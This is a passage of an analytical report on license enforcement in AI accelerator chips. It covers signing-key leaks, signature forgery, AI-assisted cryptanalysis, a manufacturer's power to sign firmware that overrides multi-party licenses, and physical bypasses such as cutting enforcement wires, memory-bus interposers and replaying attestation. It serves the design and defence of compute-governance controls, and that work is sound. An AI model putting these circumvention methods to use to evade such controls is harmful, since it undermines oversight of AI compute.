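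Sony could not replace the key on consoles already sold, because the matching public key was inside a loader that the factory had encrypted separately for each console and that Sony could not update. Sony had also signed existing game discs with keys that leaked in the same way, so a console that rejected those keys outright would have rejected its owner's games. Updates in early 2011 changed the start-up sequence to avoid the compromised loader and introduced new keys for new software. Owners could avoid these changes by staying on older versions, and in October 2012 another group published keys for the new sequence.

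A license authority would be more exposed to this mistake than Sony was, because it would keep giving new signatures to the people it restrains. If it issued a new license to each of 100,000 chips every ten days, it would sign 10,000 files a day. Any two signatures with the same *k* would be enough to recover the key, and they would be easy to find because they would also have the same *r*. Modern signing software can avoid the problem by computing *k* from the private key and the file, a method standardized in 2013. Smaller mistakes are also dangerous. In 2024, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum found that PuTTY, a popular remote-login program, always set the first nine bits of *k* to zero for one type of key, and that about 60 signatures were enough to recover such a key.

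### Stolen and misplaced keys

In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and threatened to publish the data it had stolen unless the company removed the mining limiter from its graphics cards. The leaked data included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates and their private keys. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them so that old hardware would keep working, and criminals soon used them to disguise malware as Nvidia software. The leaked keys could sign Windows programs and drivers but not GPU firmware, which the GPU checks against a different key. Nobody has reported a leak of that key.

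A 2023 theft from the computer maker MSI exposed keys used closer to the hardware. After a ransomware group published MSI's files, the firmware security company Binarly found signing keys for the firmware of 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 116. Boot Guard is Intel's secure boot for PCs. The computer's manufacturer programs a hash of its public key into fuses at the factory, and the machine refuses start-up firmware that lacks a matching signature. Because nobody can rewrite the fuses, anyone with the leaked keys can sign start-up firmware for those models for as long as the machines exist. Intel pointed out that the keys belonged to MSI, so they can't sign Intel's own code, such as microcode.

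Clevo, whose laptops many other brands sell under their own names, leaked the same kind of key without a break-in. In 2025, researchers found its private Boot Guard keys in a firmware update that anyone could download.

In July 2024, Binarly disclosed PKfail, a test key that had shipped in more than 200 product models from Acer, Dell, Intel and others. American Megatrends, a supplier of PC start-up firmware, had provided the key as a sample labeled "DO NOT TRUST". The private half turned up in a public code repository, protected by a four-character password. The key controls the list of other keys that decide which operating systems a PC may start. Anyone with the private half could approve any operating system but could not sign the start-up firmware beneath it. The key was also easier to replace than MSI's keys because it sits in rewritable memory.

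Keys from the PlayStation 5's boot ROM appeared online at the end of 2025, according to press reports. The keys decrypt start-up code rather than sign it, so they help people look for flaws but don't let anyone run altered firmware.

None of these thieves or finders is known to have been a government, though a government would probably want the firmware key of a licensed AI chip more than anyone else. In 2023, hackers working from China used a Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read the email of more than 500 people, including senior US officials. A US government review board reported the next year that Microsoft still did not know how they had obtained the key. Microsoft could stop accepting the key on its own servers, but a chipmaker would need each chip's owner to cooperate in making the chip reject a stolen key, and the owner may be the one using it.

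### Forging an RSA signature from other signatures

An HSM prevents an intruder from copying a key but not from requesting signatures, and in September 2026 researchers used such requests to produce a signature that the HSM had never made. The attack exploits a property of plain RSA, in which the signature on a number *m* is *m*^*d* modulo *n*, where *d* is again the private key and *n* is now the product of two secret primes. Multiplying the signatures on two numbers, modulo *n*, gives the signature on their product. With *n* = 33 and *d* = 7, for example, the signature on 2 is 29 and the signature on 3 is 9. Their product is 261, which is 30 modulo 33, the correct signature on 6. An attacker who has collected enough signatures can try to combine them into the one they want.

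At full size, this attack takes an enormous amount of computing. In November, cryptographers from Google DeepMind, the University of California San Diego and Inria described how two AI agents had repeated it on the same 1024-bit key with much less. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, puts the total at 391 core-years, against 1,380 in the September experiment. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and fixed their own bugs. The calculation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores, compared with five months for the earlier one. Most of the gain came from faster code and better organization rather than new mathematics. The agents worked against a software imitation of the signing device, on a test problem with a known answer.

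The attack requires about four billion signatures on numbers the attacker chooses, all obtained before the attacker picks the message to forge. It fails if the signing device computes the hash itself, because the attacker then can't choose the numbers. The attack is therefore poorly suited to a license authority. At 10,000 licenses a day, four billion signatures would take about 1,100 years, and a well-run authority would write and hash each license itself. But accepting ready-made hashes from other departments, as some companies' signing services do, would be an unnecessary risk.

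A second DeepMind paper is about factoring *n* into its two primes, which reveal the private key. The agents found a way to share preparatory work between many 1024-bit keys. The preparation takes about as much work as breaking one key, and each further key should then take about a thirtieth as much. As Antipov notes, nobody has implemented this, and the saving is an estimate from a mathematical model.

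People have been factoring larger keys by ordinary means as well. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude in September to adapt existing software to GPUs and factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in ten days with about 30 GPU-years of work. The standard estimate for the best known factoring method is that the work grows in proportion to

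exp(1.923 · (ln *n*)^(1/3) · (ln ln *n*)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1024-bit key is about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896, or roughly 900 GPU-years of work. An owner of 10,000 accelerators could do that in about a month, although the formula ignores memory and a late stage of the calculation that is hard to spread over many machines. The people a license restrains may therefore own the equipment needed to break a 1024-bit key. A 2048-bit key would take around a trillion GPU-years, which puts it out of reach of this method even for them.

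NIST, the US standards agency, has long ruled out new signatures with 1024-bit keys, though it still allows checking old ones. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, says keys of 2048 bits or more are still secure. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports that the September attack lowers the estimated security of 2048-bit and 4096-bit keys in some uses, but that the practical forgery was against a 1024-bit key.

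### The undisclosed findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that each had independently found flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are mathematical, so a better implementation would not remove them. The companies told the US government before publishing the statement. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

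On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged government agencies and businesses to upgrade immediately, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Earlier government deadlines ran as late as 2035. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points to an odd difference in tone between two notices from that day. The NSA's own notice warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while a joint notice from the NSA and two other federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the attacks are expensive now but likely to get cheaper, though that is a guess.

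The companies have not disclosed the algorithms, the key sizes, what resources an attack would take, or whether it would let anyone forge signatures. Their remark that the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics suggests that the weak schemes are older public-key ones, a group that includes RSA and ECDSA. Their statement doesn't establish whether the firmware signatures on any particular chip have become easier to forge.

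Quantum computers are a slower threat to the same two schemes. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reports that the estimated number of physical qubits (a quantum computer's basic units) needed to break 2048-bit RSA fell from a billion in 2012 to 20 million in 2019 and under a million in 2025. No machine capable of this exists yet. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that results from Google and the start-up Oratomic suggest the danger to RSA and elliptic-curve schemes may come sooner than many scientists had predicted.

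### Replacing a public key in silicon

Replacing a weak signature scheme is harder on a chip than on a website, which can switch in an afternoon, because the chip holds its manufacturer's public key, or a hash of it, in the boot ROM or in fuses. Some chips have spare keys and a fuse that retires the first one, and Nvidia lists key revocation among the H100's features. If a thief takes the first signing key, the manufacturer can sign a new release with the second, and installing that release retires the first. But an owner who has firmware signed with the stolen key can refuse the release, just as an owner with a working exploit can refuse a fix. Revocation therefore works only on chips that receive it before their owners obtain the stolen key or firmware signed with it.

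Spare keys don't help if the signature scheme fails. The code that checks signatures is also in the boot ROM, so every spare key relies on the same scheme. The manufacturer could add a second, stronger check to the firmware that loads next, but an attacker who can forge signatures would replace that firmware with a version that lacks the check. AMD replaced a weak hash function after EntrySign, but only because the weak check ran later in start-up and AMD could change it from an earlier stage that was still secure.

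The authority's key is easier to change, at least in Petrie's design, where it is stored in ordinary firmware. A manufacturer whose signatures are still secure can ship an update with a new authority key and signature scheme. Owners who can forge licenses under the old scheme would again have a strong reason to refuse the update.

Attackers can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Old signatures are no use to a forger, but the signature scheme has to stay secure for as long as any chip trusts it. A boot ROM finished in 2027 might go on sale in 2028 and still be in use in 2033, so its designer has to choose a scheme that will withstand six years of progress in AI-driven mathematics and quantum hardware.

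### Hash-based and lattice signatures

The most conservative choice for firmware is a signature built only from a hash function. To sign one bit, the signer picks two secret random numbers, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hash of each. To sign a 0, the signer reveals the first number, and anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the published hash. A 256-bit file hash needs 256 such pairs. To forge a signature, an attacker would have to recover a secret number from its published hash or find two files with the same hash. RSA and ECDSA already depend on a hash function to shorten the file, so this kind of signature adds no new mathematical assumption that could fail.

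Each set of pairs can safely sign only once. If a signer uses one set for the two-bit messages 01 and 10, all four secret numbers are revealed, and anyone can sign 00 or 11. In practice, the signer therefore prepares many sets and combines their public halves, two at a time, in a tree of hashes. A 20-level tree covers 2^20 sets, enough for about a million signatures, and the chip stores only the top hash. Each signature includes the 20 neighboring hashes that the chip needs to recompute the path to the top.

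NIST approved two schemes of this type, LMS and XMSS, in 2020. In 2022 the NSA told operators of national security systems to begin their move to post-quantum cryptography with software and firmware signing. They were to prefer the new schemes for signing by 2025 and use only those by 2030. In 2024 NIST added ML-DSA, which is based on high-dimensional grids called lattices, and SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme without the limit on use.

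| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signatures per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA (256-bit) | 64 | 64 | No practical limit |
| RSA (3072-bit) | 384 | 384 | No practical limit |
| LMS (20 levels) | 56 | 1,772 | 1,048,576 |
| SLH-DSA (smallest) | 32 | 7,856 | No practical limit |
| ML-DSA (middle size) | 1,952 | 3,309 | No practical limit |

The larger signatures would hardly matter to an accelerator that reads one license every few days, and a chip can store a hash of ML-DSA's long public key instead of the key itself. The limit on LMS signatures matters more, because an authority that signs 10,000 licenses a day would use up a 20-level tree, which holds about a million signatures, in 105 days. A manufacturer that signs a few hundred firmware releases will never reach that limit. The authority could stack several trees, or use one of the newer schemes for licenses and keep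 LMS for firmware.

With LMS, the signer must also track which one-time keys it has used. If an operator restores an HSM from an old backup, that record will be out of date and the HSM may use a key twice, which is close to Sony's mistake and can let an attacker forge a signature. NIST therefore requires the private key to stay inside hardware that cannot export it. This also makes the key harder to steal, but a fire could destroy the only copy, so a manufacturer needs several modules with separate trees from the start.

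Lattice schemes are younger, and AI systems have already broken one candidate. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a lattice signature scheme then under review at NIST. Claude worked largely on its own for about 60 hours on a design that experts had reviewed for two years (Birch, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, 2026). For the smallest test version, the attack cut the work of recovering a key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme.

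ML-DSA has fared much better. Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography on November 30, one of which describes a new quantum attack on the problem behind ML-DSA. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and that the other three papers support the security of lattice schemes. This is reassuring about ML-DSA today, but HAWK also looked sound until July, and the signature scheme in a boot ROM must stay secure for years because nobody can patch it. That is a good reason to use a hash-based scheme there.

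A designer can also require firmware to carry two types of signature, so that a forger has to break both schemes. The open-source root of trust Caliptra can already check an LMS signature alongside an ECDSA one. The same idea would strengthen m-of-n authorization, which protects against the theft of a few keys but not against a failure of the scheme that all the keys share. If nine regulators all sign with ECDSA, a mathematical advance that breaks ECDSA lets a forger produce all nine signatures. If four of them use ECDSA, three use ML-DSA and two use a hash-based scheme, breaking one scheme gives a forger at most four of the six approvals required. The chip then needs three verification routines instead of one, and each adds code that might contain a bug.

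## Can the manufacturer's signature overrule a multi-party license?

Mixing signature schemes makes licenses harder to forge, but the chip's manufacturer doesn't need to forge one. In Petrie's design, firmware checks the license, so the manufacturer can sign a version that skips the check.

### One signature against seven

The argument goes like this:

1. The license rule is part of the firmware. It consists of the authorities' public keys, the number of signatures required and the code that counts them.
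2. The chip runs any firmware that has the manufacturer's signature and a high enough version number.
3. The manufacturer can therefore sign a release with different keys, a lower threshold or no license check at all.
4. The owner installs that release and the chip accepts it, although no authority has approved anything.

Suppose five of seven governments must sign each license, but one company signs the firmware. An owner who wants to run a chip can persuade either five governments to sign a license or the company to sign firmware that doesn't require one. If a license needs *m* signatures and new firmware needs *f*, the owner needs min(*m*, *f*) parties to agree. Here that is min(5, 1) = 1, and it stays 1 if the governments raise their threshold to seven or add twenty more members.

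If each of the eight parties independently has a 5% chance of wrongly giving its approval, the chance that at least five of the seven governments do so is about 1 in 166,000. The company wrongly approves 1 time in 20, so the scheme as a whole fails about that often.

Under the same rule, any three governments can block a license by withholding their signatures, and the manufacturer can cancel that veto too by signing new firmware. Somebody has to install the firmware, but the owner of a locked chip will want to do so. Adding restrictions is harder, because the owner can refuse to install the update unless the chip needs new firmware to keep working.

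*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, treats whoever holds the license signing key as the governing authority. That is true only if replacing the firmware takes at least as many signatures as issuing a license. Otherwise the real authority is whoever signs the firmware, and that may be several people or companies. In the car industry, according to *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a manufacturer's root key typically authorizes intermediate keys, which then sign the firmware. If a chipmaker did the same, anyone who could use an intermediate key could overrule the governments. Petrie and Aarne also point out that several manufacturers make components for each accelerator. If the license check ran on the network card, the company that signs the card's firmware could remove the check.

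### When the conclusion fails

The conclusion depends on the first two steps, and a designer can change either of them.

One option is to put the rule in hardware that firmware can't change or bypass. That hardware has to include the authorities' public keys, the logic that counts signatures and the circuit that acts on the result. If only the keys were fixed in the silicon, new firmware could ignore them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design of this kind, in which hardware blocks both check the licenses and stop essential operations.

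The other option is to require the same quorum for firmware as for licenses, which gives min(5, 5) = 5. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that the power to update a chip's rules could belong to anyone from its owner to a quorum of states. Its companion, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), suggests requiring every approver to sign each update. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states, and the factory would put their public keys into the enforcing processor during assembly.

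Petrie and Aarne include a short program for checking such signatures. It ignores unlisted signers, counts each listed signer once, and accepts the firmware when it reaches the required number. The manufacturer can't get around this program if it runs in the boot ROM. But suppose the program is part of an updater that is itself firmware, and the boot ROM still checks only the manufacturer's signature. The owner can then write the manufacturer's release directly into the chip's flash memory, and the chip will start it without running the updater.

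Petrie and Aarne would also allow different thresholds for different updates. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while changing a settings file within fixed limits might need fewer signatures. An update could also change who approves later updates. The effective threshold for changing the license rule is the lowest threshold for any update that can affect it. For example, if the settings file contains the number of signatures a license needs, and four parties can edit the file, those four might be able to lower that number to one.

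The argument also matters less under a more permissive license rule. *International Security Applications* considers letting any one of several major states issue a license, so that nobody loses their chips unless all of those states refuse. The manufacturer's signature would then only add one more party that could let a chip run on its own.

### Misuse by the company or an employee

To keep a customer, a manufacturer might sign firmware that bypasses the license check. Volkswagen used its own software to evade regulation in a similar way. In 2015, US regulators announced that its diesel cars had software that recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. About 11 million cars had it. A chipmaker could be more discreet and give one signed file to one customer. Its internal test firmware might already bypass the check.

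An employee could also do this without the company's knowledge. Petrie considers one who adds a backdoor or makes a modified firmware version. A similar case occurred at AT&T, which locked the phones it sold so that they worked only on its own network. From 2012 to 2017, Muhammad Fahd bribed call-center employees who had the authority to remove the lock, and one of them received $428,500. When AT&T introduced a new unlocking system, the employees installed malware for him so that the unlocking could continue. AT&T counted about 1.9 million unlocked phones and put its losses at more than $200 million.

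An owner with $300 million in locked accelerators could pay much larger bribes. A company can require two or more employees to approve each signature, so that an attacker has to corrupt more people. But this safeguard doesn't help if the company's management orders the signing.

### Apple and the FBI

A government can also order a company to use its signing key. After two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of them had used for work. The phone imposed growing delays between passcode guesses and might erase its data after ten wrong ones. The FBI couldn't replace the software that did this, because an iPhone runs only system software signed by Apple.

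On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write and sign software for that phone that would disable the erasure, remove the delays and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. At about 0.08 seconds per guess, the FBI could then have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in under 15 minutes. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work.

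Apple refused, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, compared the software to a master key. Apple argued in court that the Act did not give the judge this power, that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and that forcing a company to write code violated its right to free speech. It also expected many similar requests to follow. The government replied that the order covered a single phone and that Apple could keep the software on its own premises. In a footnote to a March filing, the government suggested that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key if it preferred.

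No court settled the question. The day before a hearing on March 22, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. A week later the government had the data and dropped its request. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said the FBI had paid $900,000 to get in. A judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar request in a drug case that February, but his decision did not bind other courts.

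Apple never denied that it could write and sign the software. An accelerator's manufacturer could also comply, and would have a weaker argument that complying was a burden if it already had unrestricted firmware for testing. In a scheme with seven governments, the most dangerous order would come from the manufacturer's own government. The United States could order Nvidia to sign unrestricted firmware for American data centers while the other six governments still believed that the rule applied to everyone. The order might also be secret, whereas the Apple dispute was public.

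### China's questions about the H20

China has already questioned whether it can trust Nvidia in this way. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip and submit supporting documents. The H20 is a less powerful Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules.

The regulator gave its reasons in a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature". The statement contained no technical evidence that the H20 had either function. Geopolitechs notes that a summons is not a penalty and that no formal security review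 had begun.

Nvidia denied the allegation. A spokesperson said the chips had no backdoors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to an AP report carried by Fortune (2025). A few days later, Nvidia published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip from 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia contrasted such controls with optional software that the customer manages. The reply gave reasons not to build a kill switch, but no technical evidence about the H20, such as firmware source code or an outside audit.

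By August 12, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). There is no known published finding of a backdoor in the H20.

*מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* (November 2026), by Rafael Kahan of the Israeli news site ynet, cites MIT Technology Review on a claim by Congressman Bill Foster. Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could install a location-tracking system in its advanced AI chips. The industry's trade association had called requirements for location tracking unworkable in March. The article's summary describes Nvidia as already able to track its chips, but Foster said only that it could add tracking. His account is consistent with Nvidia's 2025 denial.

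The public argument was about hidden functions in chips as sold, but the signing key matters even if there are none, because Nvidia could later sign an update that adds a shutdown function. Chinese owners could refuse that update. In a shared licensing scheme, China would instead worry that Nvidia might remove the restriction for American owners. Beijing seems very unlikely to accept a 5-of-7 rule that one American company could cancel.

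### Joint signing and slow patches

The most direct remedy is for the chip to require several parties' signatures on its firmware, which means the manufacturer would have to give up its power to sign alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses how to keep an untrusted designer from abusing its "usual authority to sign firmware updates", and concludes that this appears to need secure key revocation. For example, the chip could accept the manufacturer's key during production and then retire it with a fuse before sale. The manufacturer could still be one of the required signers, which would let it block a release.

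The main drawback is delay. Suppose seven governments take 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 45 and 90 days to review a security patch. A rule that requires five signatures would take 20 days, and one that requires all seven would take 90. Twenty days is tolerable compared with the roughly three months that AMD took to get its EntrySign fix to customers, but it is far too long if owners are already exploiting the flaw.

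The reviewers also see the patch before the chips receive it, so a government that owns accelerators could use that time to exploit the flaw it fixes. *International Security Applications* describes a related trick, in which a state delays its own update until everyone else has installed theirs, leaving it the only one able to break the new rules.

An emergency route might let the manufacturer alone sign an urgent patch that expires after 14 days unless five governments confirm it. But the chip can't distinguish a security fix from a release that removes the license check, and a malicious release wouldn't enforce the 14-day limit. Hardware that the firmware can't change would have to enforce it. That hardware would also have to reject a second emergency patch, or the manufacturer could issue one every two weeks.

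Dividing the firmware would be better. The manufacturer could on its own patch the code for memory and performance, while the governments controlled only a small license program on a separate processor. Most patches would then need no outside approval. This works only if the manufacturer's code can't change the license processor's memory or bypass its halt signal.

A patch that is signed quickly still has to be installed. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each license specify the oldest firmware version the chip may run. An owner with a three-month license could then ignore an update for at most three months. *International Security Applications* instead proposes putting an expiry date on the firmware itself, perhaps one month for early releases, which are most likely to have bugs, and longer once the code is stable.

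If releases expire, any required signer can shut down all the chips by refusing to approve the next one. A state that had secretly defeated the license enforcement on its own chips would gain the most from doing this. *International Security Applications* therefore proposes letting fewer signers, such as a majority, extend the current release. But some signers could then agree to a stricter release and secretly extend the old one for their own data centers. Keeping each signer's key in a device that numbers every signature might prevent signers from approving two conflicting releases. How exactly this would work is still a research question.

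Joint signing also makes mistakes harder to repair. If a bad release stops thousands of chips from working, the parties have to agree on a replacement while the data centers stand idle. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) leaves open how a chip could recover from a bad update without weakening its security.

### Public logs, reproducible builds and audits

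If a manufacturer can still sign alone, outsiders can try to prevent it from doing so secretly. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves that a party approved an update. Proving that a party did not approve one would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key. With a public log, the manufacturer must instead show that a release was logged, because the chip refuses any release that wasn't.

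The log is a list that its operator can add to but can't rewrite unnoticed. It can use a tree of hashes like the one in LMS signatures. With 1,000 entries, a proof that a release is in the log takes about 10 hashes, or 320 bytes. The chip checks this proof and the log operator's signature on the top hash. As with joint signing, the boot ROM has to make these checks, or the manufacturer could sign firmware that skips them.

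Websites already depend on such logs. Browsers trust a site's public key because a certificate company has signed it, and Google's Chrome requires new certificates to appear in public logs. In September 2015, Google found a logged certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Employees of the security company Symantec had issued it as a test, and the company fired them. A log would also expose a chipmaker's employee who signed an unauthorized release, but only after the release existed and perhaps after the owner had installed it.

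A dishonest log operator could also show one list to the chip and another to the public. An offline chip can't compare the two, so it would need signatures from several independent witnesses who had seen the same log. This is in effect another m-of-n rule, but it should be faster than joint approval because the witnesses confirm only that a release is public and don't have to judge it.

A log entry contains only a hash, which doesn't tell anyone what the firmware does. Reproducible builds help. If the developers remove accidental differences such as time stamps, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. An auditor can then read the source, compile it and compare the result with the signed release. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would also let chip owners compile updates from open source code themselves.

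In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, intruders changed a source file while the company's server was compiling it. SolarWinds then signed the result, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded it. A second build on a clean machine would have produced a different file, so comparing the two could have exposed the change. But reproducible builds require the manufacturer to share its source code, at least with auditors, and Nvidia keeps the source of its security firmware private.

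Someone still has to review the code, and Petrie recommends reviewers with no ties to chipmakers, because a manufacturer may mainly want to keep costs down and avoid disrupting its customers. Auditing every release before chips may run it would slow patches, much as joint signing does, because a thorough review takes time. Auditing after release gets patches out faster, but a malicious release could do harm before reviewers catch it.

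An accurate log also doesn't show which release a particular chip is running. An owner could load an unlicensed release between inspections and then switch back. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists ways to catch this, including a secure hardware counter that detects firmware swaps and randomly timed attestation requests that the chip must answer quickly.

### Separate keys, and chips that accept no updates

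A manufacturer could use a different firmware key for each batch of chips. With a million chips in 100 batches, one leaked key would unlock 10,000 chips. The manufacturer would need to sign each release 100 times, which is easy, and guard 100 keys, which is harder. If the keys are all kept in the same safe, a thief might take all of them. Batch keys also don't restrain the manufacturer or a government that can give it orders.

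Apple goes further and ties its signature on an iPhone's system software to the individual phone, so a leaked copy of the software the FBI wanted would not have run on other phones. If accelerators worked this way, an employee who wanted to unlock 10,000 of them would need 10,000 signatures, and a careful company would notice. A company willing to help could still produce all the signatures in minutes.

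If a chip's license check cannot be updated, the manufacturer cannot change it by signing new firmware. Bugs in the check cannot be fixed either, as with the Tegra X1's boot ROM. The governments also could not replace a stolen license key or admit a new member, unless the fixed code let a quorum change the keys.

The same problem affects a proposed protection for chip owners. Petrie and Aarne consider a minimal firmware version that a chip could always go back to, with reduced performance, so that future rules could never make the chip unusable. But if that version had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

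### Debug and factory test modes

Engineers diagnose chip failures through a debug port, which lets them pause the chip's processors, read memory and change values. Anyone with full debug access could change the result of a license check from "no" to "yes" without replacing the firmware. Manufacturers usually disable the port with a fuse before sale or lock it so that it opens only with a signed token. If *d* signatures are enough for a token, the number of parties who have to agree becomes min(*m*, *f*, *d*). A scheme that requires five signatures for licenses and five for firmware still depends on one company if that company can sign debug tokens alone.

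Intel processors have several levels of debug access, with the highest reserved for Intel. In 2020, researchers used a firmware flaw to reach that level on some of Intel's low-power chips and extracted the key that decrypts their microcode updates. Factory modes, such as the Tegra X2's loader for unsigned code, give similar control.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues require that the enforcing processor have no debugging logic that an attacker could exploit, but don't explain how to repair or test such a processor. In OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, a finished chip normally needs a chip-specific secret token to enter a mode for analyzing returned parts, and it erases its stored data first. Erasure protects a customer's secrets but wouldn't stop an owner who only wants the chip to compute. OpenTitan therefore also has a final production state from which a chip can never enter the analysis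 mode. The manufacturer then can't use that mode to find out why a returned chip failed, which is a real drawback for such an expensive part. Letting the quorum sign debug tokens would keep repairs possible, but the governments would have to approve each token. Alternatively, the chip could permanently disable its matrix-multiplication circuits before opening the debug port, so that engineers could study its other parts but nobody could use it for AI again.

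## Can the owner probe, edit or replace the enforcing hardware?

A locked debug port closes the easiest way into a chip, but the owner still has the board, the wiring and the silicon. Physical attacks get harder the deeper they go, from swapping a part on the circuit board, which takes a soldering iron, to rewiring a circuit inside the die, which takes a laboratory and may ruin the chip. A secret read from one chip sometimes works on every other chip, even if reading it destroys the first. Editing a chip removes the license enforcement only on that chip, which then has to run for years.

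### Swapping parts on the board

The flash chip that stores a processor's firmware is the easiest target. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, note that an attacker can desolder the chip and copy it with ordinary programming tools. Putting the flash in the same package as the processor adds little protection, because an attacker can open part of the package and touch needles to the fine wires between the two dies. Secure boot stops the owner from running code altered this way, but not from restoring an old record of used licenses.

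A license check on a separate chip has a worse problem, because the owner can bypass it without altering that chip. Suppose a small security chip beside the accelerator reads the license and, if it is valid, raises the voltage on a "run" wire. The owner can cut the wire and connect the accelerator's end to a steady voltage. The accelerator then runs whether or not the license is valid.

The designer can replace the plain voltage with a signed message. The accelerator sends a random number, the security chip signs it with a private key, and the accelerator halts unless the signature is correct. A dummy chip fails this check because it lacks the key. But the check runs on the accelerator's own die, so the owner can attack that die instead, for example with a glitch. One genuine security chip could also sign for a hundred accelerators unless the factory has paired each security chip with its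 own accelerator.

The signature protects only the security chip's answer, and the chip's inputs also travel over wires that the owner can reach. The owner could send the security chip an approved copy of the firmware while the accelerator loads a different one, or feed it a slow clock while the accelerator runs at full speed. If the check, the meter and the halt mechanism are all on the accelerator's main die, the owner has to open the accelerator chip to reach the connections between them.

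The first Xbox had this weakness because Microsoft hid its start-up code in a support chip instead of the main processor. In 2002 Andrew Huang, then a graduate student at MIT, tapped the connection between the chips and read the code and a decryption key as they crossed it. Every console used the same key, so one reading was enough for all of them.

The separate enforcement processor that Petrie and Aarne propose can sit on the accelerator's die, with its own memory. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, discusses a version outside the die, in which the processor shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitors everything that goes in and out. He considers this easier to harden than many small circuits spread across a die, but warns that it creates a single point of failure, since enforcement then depends entirely on the enclosure.

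An owner has to modify each board separately, but a technician can repeat the job without understanding it, as with modchips. Anyone who opens the server can see the changes, unless the owner puts the original parts back before an inspection.

Owners could also swap whole accelerators, so that an authority tests one while another does the work. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a partial check for this. Its program measures how long each part of a GPU takes to reach each region of memory. The pattern of timings differs between dies, and the program used it to identify individual Blackwell dies with 100% accuracy. However, the test is designed for customers who rent GPUs, and an owner who controls the whole machine could probably record a genuine chip's responses and replay them.

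### Tapping the memory bus

The next layer in is the memory bus, the wires between a server's processor and its memory modules. In 2025, researchers defeated several trusted execution environments (TEEs) through this bus. TEEs are meant to protect a program and its data even from whoever runs the machine. Intel's server TEEs are SGX, which protects individual programs, and TDX, which protects virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical server). AMD's counterpart to TDX is SEV-SNP. All three encrypt the data the processor sends to memory.

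The attackers used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, had eavesdropped on this bus to see which addresses a protected program used. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, note that earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The newer attacks are far cheaper:

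| Attack | Reported equipment cost | Targets | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with DDR4 memory | Redirects memory accesses |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Records encrypted traffic |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory | Records encrypted traffic |
| DDRop (2026) | "Low-cost" | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Discards new data |

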